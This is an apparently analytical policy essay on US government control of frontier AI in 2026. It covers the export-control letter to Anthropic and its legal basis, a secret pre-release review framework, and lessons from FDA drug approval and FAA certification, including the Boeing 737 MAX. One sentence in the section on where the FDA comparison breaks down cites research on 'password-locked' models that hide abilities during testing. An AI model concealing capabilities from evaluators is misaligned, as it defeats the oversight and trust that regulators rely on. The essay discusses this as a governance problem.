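Commerce cited two sources of authority, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that regulation to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

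Both sources require an export, and BIS had long held that using software over the internet isn't one. It published advisory opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign use of controlled technology over the internet. The bill suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked this power, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

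The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory, by asking enough questions, could copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Selling the answers would then start to look like selling the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this kind of copying. The Harvard essay compares the problem to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled version. If that possibility doesn't make compiled software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The distillation argument would also apply to almost any capable hosted model, but Commerce restricted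 only Anthropic's.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on June 15. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and the Harvard essay, which draws on the letter's wording, is more skeptical of that authority. The letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that the models' answers might help someone build. That makes it harder for the government to defend the order as a control on dangerous answers.

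Another argument, based on free speech, relies on the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers are arguably informational materials. The amendment would be a serious obstacle if the government had used the sanctions law, but Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit. The export regulations have a similar exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, and the Harvard essay describes it as a plausible way for Anthropic to escape the order. The exception may be hard to apply, though, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but not download it.

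A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants. A challenger could argue that a law about transferring goods and technology doesn't clearly authorize Commerce to pull a mass-market product. The government could answer that Congress expressly mentioned emerging technologies, and that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security, a view Justice Brett Kavanaugh took in 2025. But when the Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so invoking foreign affairs would not guarantee the government a win.

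No court ruled on these arguments. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion argued that the directive went beyond what the export and sanctions laws allow, and asked the judge to set it aside. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the directive, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

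The suit therefore settled nothing, and Commerce can try the same legal theory again. A future challenger could also fail to get a ruling, because the government can impose an order overnight, get what it wants from the company in two or three weeks, and withdraw the order before a judge rules.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American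 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The delay was only about twelve days, and the limited release let some defenders use the model first. A delay that short may well be worth it for a model that can find serious security flaws. But OpenAI had no published test to pass and no published deadline for the government's answer.

The framework required by the June order could have supplied both. Officials finished it in early August but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in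 high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Vague definitions matter less for the leading developers, whose models both sides could identify in 2026, than for a company just behind them, which has to guess whether its next model will count. Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, but companies the White House had not invited could not read it to check. It was also unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments would qualify.

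Leaving out open models creates a different gap. The framework expressly does not restrict them once they are public. Restricting them then would do little good, because a developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Review before release is therefore most valuable for open models, and the framework doesn't provide it. The exclusion does spare small developers and academics a burden. The loss may be modest for most open models in 2026, which trailed the best closed ones by some months, but it would be much larger if an open model caught up.

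Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage gives more accurate results, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find and misses anything a model does inside the company during training. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, which depends on American companies' cooperation, could lose access to new models before release.

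### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Conner, who also wrote this piece, says the system came from a series of steps rather than any single one. Commerce pulled one company's models, another company then held back its own at the government's request, and officials decided when the second company could go ahead. R Street, a right-leaning think tank, objects to much the same thing and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for any AI laboratory whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

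The administration responds that developers choose whether to take part, and formally they do. No law required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Anthropic launched Fable on June 9 without a licence, and the government acted only afterwards, which is closer to ordering a recall than to licensing. The letter did impose a licence requirement, but only on two models and for 18 days. Companies can also have their own reasons to hold back a model, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos in April, before the order existed.

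The best evidence for the critics comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of BIS. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A company that hears this two weeks after Anthropic got its models back has a strong reason to volunteer.

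On that evidence, the critics are mostly right about the few companies with the most capable closed models, which can't safely treat a request from the administration as optional. Their position is in some ways worse than a licence applicant's, because an applicant normally knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal. "Licensing" is an exaggeration for the rest of the industry, since open models and many less advanced systems seem to be outside the framework. If a developer declined a review and released its model without being punished, that would be good evidence for the administration's version, but there is no public example among the leading companies.

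Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

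The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In late August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not reflect a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked for another hearing. Neither court ruled on why Commerce sent its letter. The Center for American Progress concedes that the export order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But when officials publish neither their reasons nor their standards, outsiders can't tell whether they acted to protect security or to retaliate.

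### What a statute could have changed

Several of the problems arose because Commerce acted without a law written for the purpose. It used a tool that sorts people by nationality, and the only way to comply was a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds them. A statute could have provided smaller remedies, such as an order to repair a safeguard within a week, and required written reasons and a second opinion. Kessler told the House that the letter had gone through no interagency review because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

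Anthropic's position supports this reading. Two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing. Although the company objected to the evidence and to how the government had used its power, it repeated on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

It is much less certain that a statutory agency would have made a better decision. It would have received the same report from Amazon and heard the same two accounts of how serious the weakness was. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work, yet CAISI seems to have had little influence on the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government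 had competent testers in June, and a new law would not make a cabinet secretary listen to them unless it gave their findings some formal weight.

Procedure also causes delay. If Sacks was right that the weakness put a working cyberweapon within reach of anyone with an account, then a letter that took effect within hours was very useful, and a week of notice and hearings could have been disastrous. An agency with excellent procedures would still have had to judge, on a Friday afternoon and with incomplete evidence, which side was right about the danger.

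## Drug approval by the FDA

The manufacturer of a new drug must produce evidence of its safety, and may not sell the drug until the FDA has examined that evidence and approved it. The agency therefore seldom has to settle a dispute over a new drug's danger quickly and with incomplete evidence. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes extending this kind of approval regulation to frontier AI.

On May 6, 2026, five weeks before the letter to Anthropic, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that new AI models be released only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026).

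The draft order that followed, by contrast, made everything it asked of developers voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press, its only mandatory provision told the attorney general to enforce the computer-crime law against people who use AI to break into computers. Trump still cancelled the signing an hour before it was due. When he signed a similar order in June, David Sacks denied that it would lead to an "FDA for AI", as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports. After the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes, the libertarian Cato Institute thought the government might have built an FDA for AI anyway, though one in which nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release or safe enough. That is a big difference from the FDA, because most of the FDA's value comes from its known standards of evidence.

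### Two disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely in tablets against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

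Selling a poisonous drug without testing it was legal. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with local officials and doctors they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

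Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the drug was deemed approved and the manufacturer could sell it. OpenAI's plan for CAISI has the same default.

An American company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested the rule. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. The drug has caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, but it did not go on sale in the United States. About 20,000 Americans still took it, because the company had given it to some 1,200 doctors before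 approval, without the FDA's knowledge. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 American births of deformed infants tied to the drug.

The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug and ended deemed approval, so a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not respond. Manufacturers now had to get informed consent from trial subjects, report serious side effects after a drug went on sale, and prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and it became the part of the law that economists disputed.

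### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals to find out how toxic it is and what dose people might tolerate. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, and may begin them after 30 days unless the agency objects. But it needs the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug, which would expose many more people.

The trials usually have three phases. The FDA's public guide to clinical research gives these typical figures:

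| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it work, and what did smaller trials miss? | 25–30% |

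At those rates, only 6–7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The company then submits its results, and a team of FDA experts takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. They can inspect the trial sites and question the data. They weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, so they can approve a cancer drug with side effects they would not accept in a headache pill.

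The company pays for this evidence and bears the burden of proof. If the results are ambiguous, the drug stays off the market. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would put the burden on the government instead.

The company and the agency agree in advance on an end point, the outcome that will count as success, so that the company cannot choose a flattering measure afterwards. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes how a trial can be made faster by using a surrogate end point, such as whether a tumour shrinks, which can be seen sooner than whether the patient goes into remission. The risk is that a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

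Even a large trial misses rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one case. The FDA therefore collects reports from doctors, insurers and manufacturers after approval, and searches electronic health records for patterns. It can fine companies and seek recalls, but the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Much of its remaining leverage comes from drug companies soon needing its approval for something else.

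### What the delay costs

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He used data from before 1962 to model how many new drugs companies would introduce as the market grew. The model predicted almost no fall after the law, but the average fell from more than 40 new drugs a year to about 16. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. The loss was much larger, and he estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

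Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law, which is hard to defend because the number of new drugs had begun falling before 1962, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which tightened safety checks in the 1960s but did not yet require proof of effectiveness. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law substantially reduced innovation, but that much of the decline would have happened anyway.

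Peltzman also inferred a drug's value from what doctors prescribed and patients bought, which is a weak guide when neither has good evidence that the drug works. The AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that much of this evidence exists only because the FDA gave companies a reason to produce it. A study of sales would capture little of the value of that evidence.

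By the 1980s, the main complaint was how long the FDA took to decide after trials ended. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. Its original goal was to decide 90% of urgent applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12, later cut to 10 months. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved. The US General Accounting Office (2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

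In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. Even the lowest estimate of the fees' benefit is therefore more than double the upper bound on their harm.

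The deadlines themselves may make approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, and the size of the effect is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare (the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8). Still, it is plausible that reviewers close to a deadline sometimes approve a drug despite unresolved doubts.

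The two findings are compatible. More reviewers speed up careful work, whereas a deadline can also speed it up by making it less careful. A plan that gave CAISI deadlines before it had the staff to meet them would get the pressure without the extra capacity. The gap is enormous at present: the FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, of which *Certified Safe* attributes $4.6 billion to medical products, and CAISI has about $15 million. An AI regulator would need far less than the FDA, which oversees some 30,000 medical products, but probably not that much less. (Who should pay for it is a separate problem.)

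### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful or block something good. The public can see the first mistake because its victims can be identified. People who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it would have saved them, so an agency that wants to avoid blame will tend to be too strict.

Whether the FDA is too strict seems to depend on the disease. Its usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which standard would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the usual standard is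 much too strict for pancreatic cancer and a little too lax for prostate cancer. The FDA is already more flexible with drugs for deadly illnesses, so the gap between the standard it applies in practice and the best one is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

The same weighing can be done for AI. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that review catches the danger, *H* the harm averted by catching it, *d* the days of delay, and *b* the benefit lost per day. Review pays if:

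*p* · *s* · *H* > *d* · *b* + the expected cost of false alarms

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a 30-day review costs the public $20 million a day, 1% of models are dangerous, and review catches half of those with no false alarms. The delay costs $600 million per model, and review averts the harm for one model in 200, so *H* must exceed $120 billion for the benefit to exceed the cost.

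A harm of $120 billion is large, though a pandemic or a long failure of the power grid could exceed it. *H* must be larger still if the tests are weaker, exceeding $600 billion if review catches only a tenth of dangerous models. False alarms also raise the minimum, from $120 billion to about $138 billion if the regulator wrongly holds back 5% of safe models for another 90 days. No value of *p* could justify the 30-day wait for a harm of only $1 billion, the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Because review misses half the dangerous models, it would prevent at most $500 million in expected harm, and the delay alone costs more than that.

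Choosing the right models to review would greatly lower the threshold for *H*. If a quick screening test picked out a group in which 10% of models were dangerous, *H* would need to exceed only $12 billion. This is the best argument I can find in the arithmetic for a narrow regulator over a general one.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The FDA's requirement to produce evidence before sale is the part of drug approval that carries over best to frontier AI. Developers already hire people to attack their models before release, but the AI Now Institute objects that the company chooses the methods and measures, and that these exercises look only for weaknesses. An end point agreed in advance would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand on what would count as a serious weakness.

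The FDA's leverage over companies that apply repeatedly should also carry over to an AI regulator. Salvador points out that newer models overtake a frontier model within about a year, so a developer that cheated on one application would risk slower and harsher reviews of its next one.

AI developers already often release models in stages, as with Argon and GPT-5.6. A drug trial adds a written plan for what to measure at each stage and which results would prevent the next stage. Without such a plan, a limited release can resemble thalidomide's distribution to 1,200 doctors, in which the drug spread and nobody systematically collected the results.

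*Certified Safe* turns these ideas into a full procedure, based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would need permission before starting. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which, and then specify where and how the developer could deploy the model.

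The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether the country needs a new AI agency, is more doubtful. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. Checking whether a diagnostic tool finds tumours is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong with a model that people use for almost anything.

A narrow regulator would avoid part of this difficulty, because it would test only for a few grave dangers and leave usefulness to the market. The AI Now Institute would dislike that, since it wants developers to prove benefits as well as safety. But Peltzman's complaint was about the requirement to prove effectiveness, so his estimate is weak evidence of what a safety-only review of AI would cost.

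### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no real counterpart to a clinical trial. A trial gives a drug to a sample of patients to estimate its effect on similar patients. The worst danger from a model may come from one unusually skilled and malicious user among hundreds of millions, and a random sample of users would almost certainly miss that person. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task, but they can't have participants try to start a pandemic. Every end point for such a danger is therefore a surrogate. *Certified Safe* rates both setting the safety requirements and proving that a model meets them as "deep" challenges, meaning that both need much more research before approval regulation can succeed.

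Unlike a drug, a model might also behave differently during the test. Salvador cites research showing that developers can "password-lock" a model, so that its abilities stay hidden until someone enters the right phrase.

Drugs also stay the same after approval, whereas developers keep retraining models, adjusting their safeguards and connecting them to new tools. Anthropic's repair of Fable in June changed how often it blocked ordinary programming. Developers would put off urgent repairs if every such change needed a fresh review, but without any further review the approval would soon be out of date. *Certified Safe* proposes letting a model stay in use while the developer repeats a sample of the tests. This seems sensible for small changes, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify.

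FDA approval is also slow, which makes it harder to copy for AI. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A decade of trials would outlast many generations of models, so an AI regulator would have to accept much less evidence than the FDA does.

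Approval before sale, the FDA's main control, would also come too late to prevent some of the dangers from AI. An unapproved drug in a company's freezer threatens almost nobody, but an unreleased model can do harm from the developer's own servers, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Thieves could also steal the model before the developer applies to release it. Salvador considers secret use inside the company another deep challenge and suggests protecting whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people who know. His proposal to require permission before training would cover more of these cases than a rule about sales, but the regulator would then be supervising research, with far less evidence about what the finished model could do.

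## Aircraft certification by the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration relies on industry even more heavily than the FDA, whose reviewers examine evidence that drug companies produce. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees decide, on the agency's behalf, that most of a new aircraft meets the rules. A small AI regulator would probably need similar help from developers or private evaluators. In June 2026, Amodei chose the FAA as his model for regulating AI.

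### Three approvals and a power to ground

An airliner needs separate approvals for its design, its factory and the individual aircraft before it can carry passengers. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes how a manufacturer gets the first two. The manufacturer presents its proposed aircraft, and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the agency can add special conditions, and an "issue paper" explains the problem and how to resolve it. The manufacturer then writes plans stating which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show that the design meets each rule.

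FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and the agency oversees flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. It also audits the factory's quality controls and, if they are good enough, issues a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without proving the design again. The airworthiness certificate confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

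The FAA keeps its power over a design after approving it. If a defect appears, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect all affected aircraft, repair them, or fly them differently. It can also ground the whole fleet. In January 2013 it grounded American-operated Boeing 787s after lithium batteries caught fire, and it lifted the order in April.

### Investigators outside the agency

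A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. Because the NTSB doesn't certify aircraft, it has less reason to protect the people who do. In its report on a 787 battery fire, the NTSB blamed the FAA for missing the design flaw during certification, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

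Dangerous mistakes usually don't end in a crash, so nobody would investigate them if the people involved kept quiet. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. By giving up some penalties, the FAA learns about near misses it would otherwise never hear of.

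### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA has used private people to check aircraft for more than 50 years, and Congress has authorized it to do so. The present system, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. It works like this:

1. The FAA authorizes a company to carry out certain checks and sets the limits.
2. The company appoints employees to a special unit that represents the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it was certifying the 737 MAX.
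3. The company's ordinary engineers produce the evidence that a part or system meets a rule.
4. A member of the unit examines the evidence and decides, for the FAA, whether it is good enough.
5. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating in principle on the riskiest items, and issues the certificate.

The FAA depends on delegation because it has less expertise and far fewer engineers than the manufacturers. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*. Delegation was supposed to let the agency's few experts focus on new and safety-critical designs while companies handled familiar ones. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data that the House committee cites.

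The 2005 change also gave the FAA less control over the people who represent it. Before then, the agency appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly, even if a manufacturer paid their salaries. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers handled most of their contact with the FAA. This spared the FAA's experts many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach them. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its FAA representatives, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

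An FAA office with 45 staff was responsible for supervising these 1,500 people. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, six of them senior, and they had to oversee all of Boeing's airliners.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled near a stall, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when the plane was not near a stall. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors and could push the nose down only once per activation.

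Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They wrote in their notes that emphasizing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA approved the plan.

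In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about the test, because no rule specifically required it to.

In March 2016 Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and could act at low speeds. About three hours after the program's leaders approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the change, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

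Meanwhile the FAA was handing over more of the review to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The agency had originally kept approval of the safety assessments that covered MCAS for itself. In December it accepted one and gave Boeing the authority to approve it. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of another because of errors, and at the same time told Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX on March 8.

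How much the FAA knew about the stronger software is disputed. Boeing says it told the agency about the expansion many times and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated important certification documents to describe the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general also faulted Boeing for this, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The information the FAA did receive went to groups that weren't talking to each other. The certification produced 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS.

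On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to pull it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people and raising the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other aviation authorities had.

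### What the investigations found

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the agency's poor oversight to regulatory capture. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation, under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Since the FAA certified a flawed aircraft while following the process, enforcing the process more strictly won't be enough.

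Delegation alone probably does not explain the crashes, since it was also routine during the safest period in the history of American flying. According to FAA figures quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the American death rate per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. An FAA engineer working from Boeing's outdated documents might also have missed the danger. The stronger criticism is that the FAA delegated something new before understanding it. The international panel thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have revealed the danger.

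Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also restores the FAA's role in approving the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and forbids managers from interfering with their work. These provisions address specific failures in the MAX review quite well. Deciding when to treat a modified aircraft as a new one is harder, and the inspector general's website still lists a recommendation to update the rule on this as open.

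### After the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously injured. The design was sound, but the NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

The FAA was responsible for the final approval of the Alaska aircraft, so it could not blame Boeing's self-certification for the accident. In 2019, after the crashes, it had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and had promised to review each one in person. But an inspector who looks at a finished aircraft can't see bolts behind a cabin wall, so taking back the final approval did little good without better supervision of assembly.

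In October 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general judged the FAA's methods for overseeing Boeing's production "not effective" (*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA didn't use data to decide what to audit and hadn't designed its audits to give a comprehensive picture. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

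The FAA got Boeing's attention more effectively by limiting MAX production than by seeking fines. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A fine of that size means little to Boeing. An earlier settlement of 13 investigations had cost the company $12 million up front, while its gross profits over roughly the same years exceeded $80 billion. A production cap reduces a manufacturer's sales every month until its quality improves.

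The FAA has since returned much of the authority it took from Boeing. In May 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf. That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors. The FAA (2026) announced that the two sets of inspections had produced comparable findings after eight months, and that Boeing could issue certificates for all of these aircraft from July 20, 2026. *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) reports that the monthly production cap has also risen, from 38 to 47.

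Having the FAA and Boeing inspect in alternating weeks tests a delegate well, because both inspect similar aircraft from the same factory. It is also a much better basis for restoring Boeing's authority than the FAA had in its 2023 attempt, which relied on only three inspections for the 787, according to View from the Wing. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, and they may be less careful now that the comparison is over. Both groups could also miss the same hidden defects.

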